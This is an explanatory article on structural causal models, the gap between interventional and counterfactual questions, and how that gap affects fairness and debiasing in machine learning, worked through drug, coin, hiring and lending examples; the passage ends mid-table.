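# Interventions and counterfactuals in machine learning, and what the difference means for debiasing

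## Structural causal models and the three kinds of question they answer

Causal inference is the branch of statistics and computer science that studies what happens when something changes, rather than what tends to occur together. Two of its questions look similar. An interventional question is about what would happen across a population if a variable took a certain value. A counterfactual question is about how one case that has already happened would have ended had the variable been different. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, illustrate the difference with a player who is offered 10,000 dollars for correctly predicting a coin flip, guesses heads and loses. Guessing heads wins as often as guessing tails, so the interventional effect of the guess is zero. But the coin landed tails in this game, so a guess of tails would have won, and the counterfactual effect of the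 guess is 10,000 dollars.

Debiasing means changing a machine-learning model, its data or its outputs to remove an unwanted influence on the output. A bank, for instance, may want credit scores that do not depend on an applicant's sex. Sex is then a protected attribute, meaning a characteristic that should not affect the decision. Correlations are a poor way to state that aim because they can have several causes. If women get lower scores on average, the model may be responding to sex directly or to an occupation that sex has influenced, or the women in the sample may differ from the men for some unrelated reason. A repair that suits one of these situations can do harm in another. Causal language distinguishes between them, and it also fits the form that complaints of bias usually take. In Ferenc Huszár's tutorial *Causal Inference 3*, Alice has missed a promotion, and the question is how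 likely she would have been to get it as a man, given everything else about her. Huszár points out that a promotion system may be fair on the whole and still have discriminated against Alice. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) lists explaining model decisions and fairness across protected attributes among the growing uses of counterfactual reasoning in AI.

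### Equations, graphs and interventions

Both questions get an exact meaning from a structural causal model, a formalism due largely to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The model is a set of equations, one per variable, that compute each variable from its causes and from background factors. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, write each equation as

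v_i ← f_i(pa_i, u_i)

where pa_i stands for the values of the variable's direct causes, its "parents", and u_i for the background factors that enter its equation. The arrow marks an assignment and runs one way only: changing a cause changes its effect, never the reverse. The background factors, U for short, are everything outside the model that makes one case differ from another. They have a probability distribution P(u), and all the chance in the model sits there. In a model without causal loops, once U has a value the equations fix every other variable, so a setting u of the background factors can stand for one patient, one customer or one applicant.

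Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate this with an invented drug. The model has three variables: whether a patient has hypertension (Z), whether the patient takes the drug (X) and whether the patient survives (Y). There are four independent background factors, each either 0 or 1. U_r is natural resistance to the disease, which a quarter of patients have. U_z, U_x and U_y are further sources of variation, equal to 1 with probability 0.95, 0.9 and 0.7. The equations, in words, are these:

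- Only resistant patients develop hypertension, and they do so if U_z = 1, which is to say 95% of the time.
- Physicians prescribe the drug against hypertension. Patients with hypertension take it if U_x = 1 (90% of them), patients without it if U_x = 0 (10%).
- With the drug, resistant patients survive and all others die. Without it, resistant patients survive if U_y = 1 (70%) and the others survive if U_y = 0 (30%).

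A model's causal graph has an arrow from one variable to another wherever the first appears in the second's equation, but it omits the form of the equations. By convention, a dashed, two-headed arrow joins two variables that share background factors. The drug model's graph is Z → X → Y, with a dashed arrow between Z and Y because resistance enters both equations.

Resistance is a confounder here, meaning a common cause of the treatment and the outcome. It makes patients more likely to receive the drug, through hypertension, and it also affects whether they live. A mediator is a variable through which a cause acts on an outcome. In this model the drug is the mediator between hypertension and survival, since hypertension affects survival only by prompting a prescription. In the credit example, occupation would be a mediator between sex and score, and much of the argument over debiasing is about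 whether to remove the influence that passes through such a variable.

An intervention, written do(X=x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves all other equations and the distribution of the background factors unchanged. Bareinboim and colleagues use a pair of dice to show how this differs from observation, where X is the sum of the two dice and Y is the difference. If an observer sees a sum of 2, the difference must be 0, since both dice show a one. If the observer instead reports the sum as 2 whatever the dice show, which is do(X=2), the chance that the difference is 0 remains one in six, because X carries information about Y but has no effect on it.

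The potential outcome Y_x is the value Y would take in a given case if X were set to x. In a structural causal model, solving the altered equations for that case's u gives this value. Statisticians already had the idea from Jerzy Neyman's work on experiments in the 1920s and Donald Rubin's work in the 1970s, and many of them start from potential outcomes without using the equations. In both approaches, an assumption called consistency connects potential outcomes to the data. If a patient took the drug, their observed outcome equals Y_1, the outcome with the drug. Their Y_0, the outcome without it, is not observed, so no data set contains both outcomes for the same person.

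### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts questions into a hierarchy of three rungs called seeing, doing and imagining. His note *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* gives an example of each: what we can infer about a disease from a symptom, whether an aspirin will cure my headache, and whether it was the aspirin that stopped it. Each rung has its own procedure for computing a numerical answer from a complete model. In the drug example, these procedures need only addition, because with four binary background factors there are just sixteen settings of u.

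Seeing concerns conditional probabilities such as P(Y=1 | X=1), the share of survivors among those who took the drug. To calculate it, we run the equations for all sixteen settings, add up P(u) over those that yield both X=1 and Y=1, and divide by the total for those that yield X=1. This gives a survival rate of 0.215/0.29, or 0.74. Among patients who did not take the drug, the rate is 0.227/0.71, or 0.32, so the drug looks very effective from hospital records alone.

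A question about doing concerns P(Y=1 | do(X=1)), the probability of survival if everybody took the drug. To compute it, we replace the equation for X with the constant 1, run the altered model for all sixteen settings, and add up P(u) wherever Y=1, which gives 0.25. With X set to 0 for everybody, the answer is 0.40, so on average the drug lowers survival by 15 percentage points. A randomized trial makes the same kind of replacement in the real world, by using a coin toss instead of the physician's judgment to decide who gets the drug.

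Imagining requires both the original model and the altered one, in which X is set to 1. An example is the probability that patients who went without the drug and died would have lived had they taken it, written P(Y_1=1 | X=0, Y=0). The condition after the bar refers to the world as it was and the event before it to a world in which X was 1, and no expression on the two lower rungs can combine them. The calculation runs every setting u through both models and adds up P(u) only where the original gives X=0 and Y=0 and the altered one gives Y=1. The sum is 0.0105. Dividing it by 0.483, the share of patients who went without the drug and died, gives 0.022. For patients who went without the drug and survived, the chance that they would still have survived with it is 0.0245/0.227, or 0.108.

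The chance of surviving with the drug is 0.74, 0.25, 0.022 or 0.108, depending on the question. These answers are consistent because each is the share of resistant patients in a different group, and in this model a patient on the drug survives if and only if that patient is resistant. Resistant patients make up 74% of those who took the drug, because physicians prescribe it for hypertension and only resistant patients have hypertension. They make up 25% of the population, which is the relevant group when everybody takes the drug. Among those who went without it, about 5% are resistant. Without the drug, most resistant patients live and most others die, so the share is 2% among those who died and 11% among those who survived.

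One can also sort the patients by both of their potential outcomes at once. The shares below follow from the model's equations.

| Fate of the patient | Whole population | Took the drug | Went without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survives either way | 0.175 | 0.519 | 0.035 |
| Survives only with the drug | 0.075 | 0.222 | 0.015 |
| Survives only without the drug | 0.225 | 0.078 | 0.285 |
| Dies either way | 0.525 | 0.181 | 0.665 |

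The average loss of 15 points is the difference between the 22.5% of patients whom the drug would kill and the 7.5% whom it would save. The table also shows that the physicians' actual practice, under which 44% of patients survive, is better than giving the drug to everybody (25%) or to nobody (40%). Bareinboim and colleagues also conclude from the counterfactual figures that the physicians were mostly right to withhold the drug, since nearly 90% of those who survived without it would have died with it.

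Huszár notes that an interventional probability is the average of the corresponding counterfactual probabilities over the observed population. In the drug example, patients who took the drug and lived contribute 0.215, those who took it and died contribute nothing, those who went without it and died contribute 0.0105, and those who went without it and lived contribute 0.0245. These add up to 0.25, the interventional probability. In general, the counterfactual probabilities cannot be recovered from this average. The practical reason, Pearl notes, is that nobody can rerun a trial without the drug on the same subjects who received it. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that the recovery is impossible for almost every model.

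Getting from seeing to doing is often feasible without an experiment, provided the causal graph is right. A quantity is identified if the available data together with the stated assumptions fix it uniquely. In the drug example hypertension accounts for the whole association between resistance and prescription, so an analyst who has recorded it can use the adjustment formula

P(Y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(Y | x, z) P(z)

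which takes the survival rate on the drug separately for patients with and without hypertension and weights the two by how common hypertension is in the population. All drug-takers with hypertension survive, and about 1.6% of those without it. Hypertension occurs in 23.75% of patients, and the weighted average is 0.25, the correct interventional answer, from records alone. There is no similar formula that turns the same records into the figure of 0.022 on the strength of the graph alone. For that the analyst needs to know something about the equation for survival itself.

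### Abduction, action, prediction

Summing P(u) over several models at once defines a counterfactual probability, but it is an awkward way to compute one. Pearl's three-step procedure gives the same result.

1. Abduction: use what was observed to infer the background factors, replacing P(u) by P(u | evidence).
2. Action: intervene, replacing the equation for X by the constant x.
3. Prediction: run the altered equations with the inferred background factors and read off Y.

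For a patient who went without the drug and died, abduction leaves two of the four fates in the table, "survives only with the drug" and "dies either way". Their shares among patients who went without the drug are 0.015 and 0.665, so rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the first a probability of 0.022. The action step sets X to 1, so the patient now takes the drug. In the prediction step, the patient survives under the first fate and dies under the second, so the probability of survival is again 0.022.

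When the evidence fully determines the background factors, the recipe returns a single value. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) gives an example in which a person's income is 0.5 + 0.2N + U_I, where N is nationality, coded 0 or 1, and U_I collects everything else that affects income. If a person with N=1 has an income of 0.9, abduction gives U_I = 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.2. Changing N to 0 while keeping U_I the same gives 0.7, the income this same person would have had. A debiasing method can feed the altered record to a model and check whether the decision changes, which is roughly how counterfactual fairness works. The result depends on the equation, though, and the paper notes that a different graph or functional form would give a different value.

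The abduction step turns an intervention into a counterfactual. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) defines a counterfactual as the state of the whole system under do(X=x), computed from the same realization of the noise as the actual outcome. A LessWrong explainer, *What is a counterfactual?*, illustrates this with a game of chance: to say how a game would have gone after a different move, one has to know whether the replay would use the same die roll or a fresh one. A fresh roll is enough for an intervention.

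The same choice arises with driving world models, which are neural networks that generate video of the road ahead for a given action of the car. Suppose a recorded drive consists of a history H, an action and a continuation F, and an engineer wants to know what a different action a' would have led to. The usual approach is to give the network H and a' and sample from p(Y | H, a'). *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) argues that the target is instead p(Y_a' | H, F), the outcome in the same realized world, with the other road users moving as they in fact did. The usual approach doesn't use F, so if the recorded drive ended in an accident with a pedestrian who stepped off the kerb after H, the pedestrian may be absent from the generated video. Such a video can show a plausible future but tell the engineer little about whether braking would have prevented that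 accident.

*The difference between intervention and counterfactuals* (van Amsterdam, 2021) gives a numerical example in which abduction goes badly wrong even though the estimated average effect is right. In a simulated randomized trial, outcomes have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 under treatment 0, and a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2.5 under treatment 1. An analyst fits a linear regression that assumes the same spread in both arms. The estimated effect, 9, is exactly right. But for a patient who received treatment 1 and scored 15, the regression attributes the extra 5 points to the patient's background factors, carries them over unchanged, and puts the outcome under treatment 0 at 6, which is 50 standard deviations above that arm's mean. A model that allows for the different spreads puts the patient 2 standard deviations above the mean in both arms, which gives an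 outcome of 1.2 under treatment 0. Van Amsterdam calls this the correct answer, and in his simulation it is. For real patients, we would also have to assume that somebody who does unusually well on one treatment would do equally unusually well on the other. A rule that matches outcomes in one world to outcomes in the other is called a coupling, and the data from the two arms of a trial do not determine it.

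Balke and Pearl (1994) observed in *Counterfactual Probabilities* that any network of conditional probabilities is compatible with several sets of equations, which give different answers to the same counterfactual question, so the answer depends on the mechanisms the equations describe. They also noted that the probabilities alone are often enough to put informative bounds on the answer.

### Other things that people call counterfactual

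The debiasing literature also uses "counterfactual" in looser senses. Huszár complains that some writers apply the word to almost any technique related to causality. Wang and colleagues explain that Y_1 and Y_0 are both potential outcomes before treatment, and that afterwards one is factual and the other counterfactual, but many papers in the potential-outcomes tradition use "potential outcome" and "counterfactual" interchangeably. An average such as E[Y_1 − Y_0] may therefore be called counterfactual although it is an interventional quantity. The notation is a more reliable guide than the label. An expression that concerns one altered world at a time belongs to the second rung, while one that joins two worlds for the same case, such as P(Y_1=1 | Y_0=0), belongs to the third.

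"Counterfactual" has yet another meaning in explainable AI, the field that tries to make the decisions of opaque models understandable. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed telling a rejected loan applicant, for example, that their income was £30,000 and that with £45,000 they would have been offered the loan. The explanation gives a small change to the inputs, ideally the smallest, that would have changed the model's output. It requires no knowledge of how the world works, as Wachter and colleagues say, because their definition holds all other variables constant while the chosen ones change. In a structural causal model, a change in income would also change whatever income affects, such as savings or place of residence, before the lender's model scored the applicant again.

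In *From What Ifs to Insights*, Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025) use an if-then sentence to contrast causal inference with explainable AI. In causal inference, the researcher picks the "if" and estimates the "then", whereas in explainable AI, the researcher starts with the desired "then" and searches for an "if" that produces it. They add that the explanation reflects correlations in the training data, so it may recommend changes that would achieve nothing in reality. For example, a job applicant might learn that listing Python on their résumé would have led to an interview. This is true of the screening model, but it doesn't show whether learning Python would make anyone better at the job.

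Even within explainable AI, "counterfactual" has more than one meaning. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) uses the definition of the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, for whom "if A were the case, B would be the case" is true when B holds in all the closest worlds in which A holds. An explanation must therefore cover every input at the minimum distance, not just one nearby input with a different prediction. In one of the paper's examples, two inputs tie for closest, each differing from the original in a single feature, so the explanation is a disjunction: the prediction would have changed if either feature had been different. This requirement is stricter than that of Wachter and colleagues, but the explanation is still a statement about the classifier, and it uses distance between inputs where Pearl's account uses background factors.

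## Two models that agree in every experiment but not about individuals

In the simulated trial from *The difference between intervention and counterfactuals*, an analyst could have detected the error in the first regression by comparing the spread of outcomes in the two arms. Such errors are not always detectable from data. Two structural causal models can produce the same records and the same result in every experiment on their variables, yet imply opposite answers about what would have happened to a particular person. The standard example, from *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models* (Pearl, 2009), uses only two fair coins.

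### Two fair coins

A patient called Joe takes the treatment in a very large randomized trial and dies. Half the patients in each arm recover and half die, so the treatment has no average effect. Pearl asks whether Joe died because of the treatment, despite it or regardless of it. Let X=1 stand for treatment and Y=1 for recovery, as in the version that Bareinboim and colleagues give (in Pearl's own, Y=1 is death). Both of these models fit the trial:

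Model 1: X = U1, Y = U2

Model 2: X = U1, Y = X·U2 + (1 − X)(1 − U2)

The background factors U1 and U2 are independent, and each is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2, so each of their four combinations has probability 1/4. In Model 1 the treatment has no effect on any patient. In Model 2 it affects every patient, since those with U2=1 recover only if they get the treatment and those with U2=0 recover only if they don't. Y_0 and Y_1 are the outcomes without and with treatment.

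| U1 | U2 | X | Model 1: Y | Y_0 | Y_1 | Model 2: Y | Y_0 | Y_1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In both models, each combination of X and Y appears in exactly one row, so the records look the same. Y_0 equals 1 in two of the four rows, and so does Y_1, so the probability of recovery is 1/2 under both do(X=0) and do(X=1). If an experiment sets Y, X is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 in both models. If it sets both variables, there is nothing left to observe.

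Joe has X=1 and Y=0. In both models only the third row fits that evidence, so the abduction step gives the same result, U1=1 and U2=0. The models differ at the prediction step. P(Y_0=1 | X=1, Y=0) is 0 in Model 1, which means Joe would have died anyway, and 1 in Model 2, which means he died because of the treatment. Pearl adds that asking about a group of such patients instead of Joe doesn't help.

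Huszár's *Causal Inference 3* describes a counterfactual as a prediction about a case's unobserved twin, who has the same background factors but lives in the altered world. Experiments provide a sample of originals and a sample of twins, but they don't show who is whose twin. In Model 1, a patient who dies under treatment has a twin who dies without it, while in Model 2 that twin recovers. If a share p of the patients respond as in Model 2 and the rest as in Model 1, all experiments come out as before, and the probability that Joe would have recovered without treatment is p. This trial is therefore compatible with any probability from 0 to 1, though other trials leave a narrower range.

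*What is a counterfactual?* gives a less extreme pair of models, using a game of chance. A player wins by naming a number within one of what a die shows. Mary names 2 and loses, so the die must show 4, 5 or 6. With the same roll, naming 4 would have won in two of those three cases. But if the dealer rolls with one hand for players who name 2 and the other for players who name 4, naming 4 would have meant a fresh roll and a chance of 1/2. If we sent a thousand players to different tables and told them what to bet, the win rates would be the same for both kinds of dealer.

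### The same models as a hiring process

Let X be the sex shown on a job application, 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and let Y=1 mean that the applicant makes the shortlist. In Model 1, U2 is something unrelated to sex, such as whether the applicant has the right experience. In Model 2, U2 is which of two recruiters happens to open the file. One shortlists all the women and none of the men, and the other does the reverse.

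In both models, half the women and half the men make the shortlist, so the process satisfies demographic parity, the requirement that outcomes have the same distribution in every group. An auditor who assigns male and female names to applications at random will also find that the name has zero average effect. Yet in Model 2, every decision would have been different if the application had shown the other sex. A rejected applicant who complains that they would have made the shortlist as the other sex is wrong in Model 1 and right in Model 2. A debiasing method that aims to remove the average effect of sex would find nothing to remove in either model.

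The auditor could learn more by recording which recruiter read each file. The effect of a female name would then be +1 among the files one recruiter read and −1 among the other's. The two models match only while U2 is unmeasured, because measuring it makes it an ordinary variable. Even then, as with the dealer's two hands, a conclusion about one applicant requires assuming that changing the sex on the form would not have sent it to the other recruiter.

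"Experiment" here means setting some variables for each case and recording one outcome. Testing the same case again may add information. Pearl points out that if each patient's response to the treatment stays the same over time, we can learn more by later treating the survivors in the untreated arm. In Joe's trial, the share of these survivors who then die must equal the share of dead treated patients who would have recovered without treatment. An auditor could similarly resubmit a rejected application with only the sex changed. This gives the counterfactual answer if nothing about the recruiter has changed, which is doubtful if the recruiter remembers the first version.

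*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) discusses this in terms of realizability, a concept from Raghavan and Bareinboim. A counterfactual distribution is realizable if some physical procedure can draw samples from it that preserve any dependence between outcomes of the same unit. Some distributions on the third rung are realizable. The joint distribution of Y_0 and Y_1 generally is not, because sampling from it requires observing both Y_0 and Y_1 for the same unit.

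### Conditioning before and after an intervention

Questions about bias usually come with some information about the person, such as a test score. If the protected attribute affects that information, it matters whether the score comes from the actual world or from the altered one. The expression P(Y | do(a), z) takes it from the altered world. Bareinboim and colleagues define it as

P(Y | do(a), z) = P(Y, z | do(a)) / P(z | do(a))

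which contains only interventional quantities. In P(Y_a | z), by contrast, z is what somebody observed before any intervention, and only Y belongs to the altered world.

*Conditioning on Post-treatment Variables* (Pearl, 2015) describes the interventional and counterfactual quantities as procedures. For the first, we expose the whole population to the treatment, pick out the people who then have Z=z, and report their outcomes. For the second, we pick out the people who have Z=z now and ask what their outcomes would have been under the treatment.

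A small example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose a biased test gives everyone in group A=1 ten extra points, so that score = U + 10A, where U is ability. In both groups, U is equally likely to be 50 or 60. Candidates then take a training course, which they pass if U is at least 60, regardless of group.

If we set A to 1 for everybody, the scores are 60 and 70. Those who score 60 have an ability of 50 and fail the course, so P(pass | do(A=1), score=60) = 0. A candidate who in fact scored 60 with A=0 has an ability of 60, and would have scored 70 and passed with A=1, so the counterfactual probability P(pass_{A=1} | A=0, score=60) is 1. If we know only that the score was 60, and the two groups are equally large, the candidate is equally likely to have either level of ability, so P(pass_{A=1} | score=60) is 1/2.

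An analyst who uses P(Y | do(a), z) can reach a badly wrong conclusion. When everybody has A=0, all who score 60 pass, and when everybody has A=1, none who score 60 pass. At that score, membership of group 1 appears to make every candidate fail, although it never changes whether anybody passes. This happens because the people who score 60 when everybody has A=0 are not the same people who score 60 when everybody has A=1. As Pearl explains, the group with Z=z in P(Y | do(a), z) can gain and lose people as the intervention varies, while in P(Y_a | z) it contains the same people throughout.

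In Pearl's example, education affects skill, and skill alone determines salary. Among people who reach a given skill level after their assigned schooling, the amount of schooling has no effect on salary. But more schooling would have changed what people now at that level earn, because some of them had none and would have become more skilled. Pearl considers the first effect a useful intermediate step in calculations but has never seen anyone pose it as a research question. The second effect is what people normally want to know about a group they have already observed. In an example from the 2009 chapter, a physician who has examined a patient wants to know the effect of a treatment given symptoms that the treatment would change.

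The two expressions are equal when the intervention cannot affect Z, for example if Z is the applicant's age and A is the name on the form. They may also be equal when it can affect Z. If A influences Z and Y separately, and Z and Y share no other cause, then Z carries no information about how a person would respond, and both expressions reduce to P(Y | do(a)). In hiring or lending, however, many of the facts on file, such as occupation or income, are mediators between the protected attribute and the decision, and for these one has to choose which expression to use.

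### The causal hierarchy theorem

Nearly every structural causal model has a counterpart that agrees with it in every experiment but not about individuals, as in the two-coin example. This follows from the causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues. Informally, the theorem is that the three rungs remain distinct for almost any model, so complete knowledge of one rung does not answer all the questions on the next.

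Formally, the third rung of the true model M* collapses to the second if every model that agrees with M* on all interventional probabilities also agrees with it on all counterfactual ones. The definition is analogous for any other pair of rungs. Bareinboim and colleagues consider models without causal loops, with finitely many variables that each take finitely many values. A finite list of K counterfactual probabilities then determines everything such a model implies on any rung, so each model corresponds to a point in a K-dimensional cube, and models with identical lists share a point. They prove that the points at which any collapse occurs form a set of Lebesgue measure zero, meaning that they take up no volume.

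"Almost never" here means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being one that collapses. Such models still exist, just as a line drawn on a square exists even though it has no area and a dart thrown at random will miss it with probability 1. But real systems aren't drawn at random from a smooth distribution. Engineers routinely build exactly deterministic devices, so we can't infer from the theorem how common the exceptions are in practice.

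The first of the proof's two parts shows that the second rung never collapses to the first. In the two-coin example, a rival model sets X=1 when the coins match and Y=U1, except that Y is also 1 when X=1, U1=0 and U2=1. Without intervention, the exception never applies, because X=1 requires matching coins, so the model produces the same records as Models 1 and 2. Under do(X=1), the exception applies a quarter of the time and raises the recovery rate to 3/4, which a randomized trial would reveal.

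The second part has to find a change to the equations that no experiment can reveal. The idea is to take two settings of the background factors that lead to different outcomes in one altered world, and to swap those outcomes with some small probability. That world contains the same outcomes in the same proportions as before, but they now belong to different cases. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, give a minimal version. Half of a population recovers with or without treatment, and half dies with or without it. The rival model shifts a share ε, less than one half, out of each group:

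| Type of patient | Y_0 | Y_1 | Original share | Altered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 − ε |
| Recovers only with treatment | 0 | 1 | 0 | ε |
| Recovers only without treatment | 1 | 0 | 0 | ε |
| Dies either way | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 − ε |

The recovery rate is 1/2 in both arms before and after the change, but the share of patients whom the treatment saves, P(Y_1=1, Y_0=0), rises from 0 to ε. As ε approaches 1/2, the population approaches that of Model 2.

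Bareinboim and colleagues construct a rival to the drug model from the previous section in the same way. Some resistant patients with hypertension survive only if they take the drug. Most of them have physicians who prescribe it when hypertension is present, and a few have physicians who prescribe it only when hypertension is absent. The rival model takes 0.5% of the population from each of these two groups and changes when they take the drug. Half of the people moved now take it whether or not they have hypertension, and the other half never take it. Whether an experiment induces hypertension or prevents it, the same number of patients take the drug and the same number survive as in the original model. But the probability that a patient would survive both with and without hypertension is 0.005 higher in the rival model. The method requires only some non-trivial probabilistic relationship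 between the variables, which almost every model has.

In effect, the proof changes the coupling, which is how outcomes in different worlds are related, but keeps the distribution within each world the same. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) treats the coupling as a modelling choice. It describes a counterfactual model as a procedure for drawing outcomes in several parallel worlds at once, with each world's outcomes following the correct interventional distribution. For models with independent background factors, the paper proves that this description is equivalent to structural equations. An analyst who writes down structural equations has therefore chosen a coupling, perhaps without realizing it.

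The problem also affects models learned from data. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) extends the theorem to models that describe a system at a coarser level than its true variables, where agreement on a lower rung again almost never guarantees agreement on a higher one. *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) discusses simulated robot tasks, in which a counterfactual should compare two actions under the same hidden disturbances, such as friction or a small shift in an object's position. Two learned models may agree on every visible trajectory and still imply different disturbances for the same run. To prevent this, the paper requires exogenous isomorphism, a one-to-one correspondence between the background factors of the two models, so that "the same episode" has the same meaning in both.

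### What the theorem leaves possible

Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading their theorem as a general impossibility result. It concerns inference from data alone, and assumptions, such as the causal graph behind the adjustment formula, can supply what the data lack. A single undetermined probability is also enough to keep a rung from collapsing, even if others on that rung can be determined.

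An invented example of theirs contains one that is. Patients choose between a human doctor and an AI physician, and three quarters choose the AI. Of those who choose the human, 80% survive, and of those who choose the AI, 90% do. A randomized trial reverses the ranking, with survival of about 94% under human doctors and 89% under the AI. We can then ask how the patients who chose the human would have fared with the AI, P(Y_1=1 | X=0), which is a counterfactual because it joins an actual choice to a different treatment. The trial's figure for the AI, 0.8875 before rounding, is an average over both kinds of patient, so

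0.8875 = 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × P(Y_1=1 | X=0)

and the unknown is 0.85. The same calculation gives 0.98 for the patients who chose the AI, had they seen a human. Each group would have done better with the physician it did not choose. Neither the records nor the trial could have shown this separately, but together they determine it. They don't determine whether a particular patient who died under the AI's care would have lived under a human's, because that question also conditions on the outcome.

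### When the rungs coincide

The simplest exception to the theorem is a model in which X is a fair coin and Y = X. In experiments, Y is always 1 when X is set to 1 and always 0 when X is set to 0, so every case must have Y_1=1 and Y_0=0, and there is only one way to pair the two outcomes. Someone with X=1 and Y=1 would certainly have had Y=0 if X had been 0. Any other model that matches the experimental results must give the same answer for this person, so the third rung collapses to the second. Ibeling and Icard note that the same is true of every fully deterministic model. For a single pair of outcomes, only one of them needs to be certain, since a constant can be paired with anything in only one way.

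However, experiments cannot establish that a relation has no exceptions. If Y differed from X once in a billion cases, we would still expect Y to equal X in all of a million trials. Ibeling and Icard call a hypothesis verifiable if some sequence of statistical tests converges on it when it is true and keeps the risk of wrongly accepting it below a fixed bound when it is false. They prove that no hypothesis strong enough to justify arbitrary counterfactual conclusions from experiments is verifiable, even for someone who can run every conceivable experiment at each step. Any model whose experimental results determine all its counterfactuals has others arbitrarily close to it whose results do not, and no finite amount of data can exclude all of them.

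The choice between two such models matters little in a nearly deterministic system, because a one-in-a-billion exception hardly changes any counterfactual probability. It matters much more when outcomes vary as much as hiring decisions or survival after treatment. The assumption that fixes the coupling between an individual's possible outcomes then has to come from knowledge of the mechanism. That knowledge is available for a neural network with fixed weights and no random sampling, since anyone with access can rerun the network on an altered input. We can't do the same with a recruiter, a labour market or a patient's body.

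## Deciding which quantity a debiasing goal requires

Many debiasing goals need no coupling between worlds, so it helps to write the goal as a probability and check which rung it is on before choosing a method. Tang, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning*, review fairness criteria and warn against picking one that doesn't match the discrimination an organisation wants to remove. Their running example is a music school reviewing its admissions. The school may want to correct past decisions, for instance by admitting a student it wrongly turned away, or to distribute places fairly among this year's applicants. Correcting a past decision means asking what would have happened to a particular student, whereas the school can often state a fair distribution in terms of admission rates or average effects.

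The table below shows which quantity each debiasing goal requires, using a lender as the example. A is the applicant's sex (1 for a woman), M is the applicant's job, and Y=1 means a refusal. The image classifier and the network f in two of the rows are separate systems.

| Goal | Quantity to examine | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| The lender refuses women and men equally often | P(Y=1 \| A=1) − P(Y=1 \| A=0) | Observational |
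| Sex has no average effect on refusals | P(Y=1 \| do(A=1)) − P(Y=1 \| do(A=0)) | Interventional |
| Sex would have no average effect if everybody had job m | P(Y=1 \| do(A=1, M=m)) − P(Y=1 \| do(A=0, M=m)) | Interventional |
| An image classifier stays accurate when the background changes | P(correct \| do), for each b | Interventional |
| Sex has no average effect except through the jobs people take | E[Y_{1,M_0}] − E[Y_0] | Counterfactual |
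| The lender would have treated this refused woman the same as a man | P(Y_0=1 \| A=1, M=m, Y=1) | Counterfactual |
| This woman's refusal was due to her sex | P(Y_0=0 \| A=1, Y=1) | Counterfactual |
| The network's output for this record depends on the sex field | f(1, m) − f(0, m) | Counterfactual, about the network only |

Meeting the goal in one row doesn't guarantee meeting the goals in the others. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) shows that a predictor can satisfy demographic parity without being counterfactually fair. Counterfactual fairness requires that a person's prediction would have been the same if their protected attribute had been different. The hiring process with two recruiters satisfies demographic parity but not this requirement.

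### The network and the world

A claim about what a model "would have" produced can be about the network alone or also about the world that supplied its input. Suppose the lender uses a network that reads two fields, the applicant's sex (A) and whether the applicant works part-time (M=1). Its risk score f(A, M) is 0.3 for full-time workers of either sex, 0.5 for men who work part-time and 0.9 for women who work part-time. A woman who works part-time applies and gets 0.9.

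To find out what the network would have produced if the sex field had been different, an engineer can go through Pearl's three steps:

1. Abduction: the score's equation is Y = f(A, M), which contains no background factors, and both inputs are on record. There is nothing to infer.
2. Action: set the sex field to 0 and leave the job field at 1.
3. Prediction: rerun the network, which gives 0.5.

For a deterministic network, this answer is exact. It requires no assumptions about people, because the intervention changes the form after the applicant's life has already determined the other field's contents.

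Now suppose the question is what score this applicant would have received had she been a man. Her job might have been different too, so the model needs a second equation, M = g(A, U_M), in which U_M stands for everything besides sex that affects whether she works part-time. The steps become:

1. Abduction: infer U_M from the fact that she is a woman who works part-time.
2. Action: set A to 0 in her life, and not merely on the form.
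3. Prediction: recompute her job as M_0, then run the network on (0, M_0).

The network contains no information about U_M, so rerunning it won't help with the abduction step. Population figures help a little. If 80% of women and 20% of men work part-time, and sex and job have no common cause, then at most 20 women in 100 would have worked part-time as men. So between 0 and 25% of the women who work part-time would also have done so as men. Their average score as men would have been between 0.30 and 0.35, whereas editing the form gives all of them 0.5. This applicant's score as a man would have been either 0.3 or 0.5.

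The gap would be wider for a network that ignores the sex field and gives 0.3 to everyone in full-time work and 0.9 to everyone in part-time work. Changing the field never changes the score, so the network passes this test on every record. But women's scores average 0.78 and men's 0.42, because a larger share of women work part-time. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the lender considers part-time work a legitimate reason for a higher score, which the test cannot settle. The test also does not justify an engineer's report that a woman "would have been treated the same as a man", because it changes only the form, and she might have held a different job had she been a man.

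### Direct and indirect effects

If an attribute affects a decision both directly and through a mediator, "the effect of the attribute" can mean several things. In *Nested Counterfactual Identification from Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments*, Correa, Lee and Bareinboim (2021) give the example of exercise, which may prevent heart disease partly by improving cholesterol levels. They ask how much heart disease exercise prevents by other means. In lending, the corresponding question is how much of the effect of sex on refusals does not pass through the applicant's job.

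Suppose that loan officers now make the decisions and that the network's four scores are their refusal rates:

| Mean of Y | Full-time (M=0) | Part-time (M=1) |
|---|---|---|
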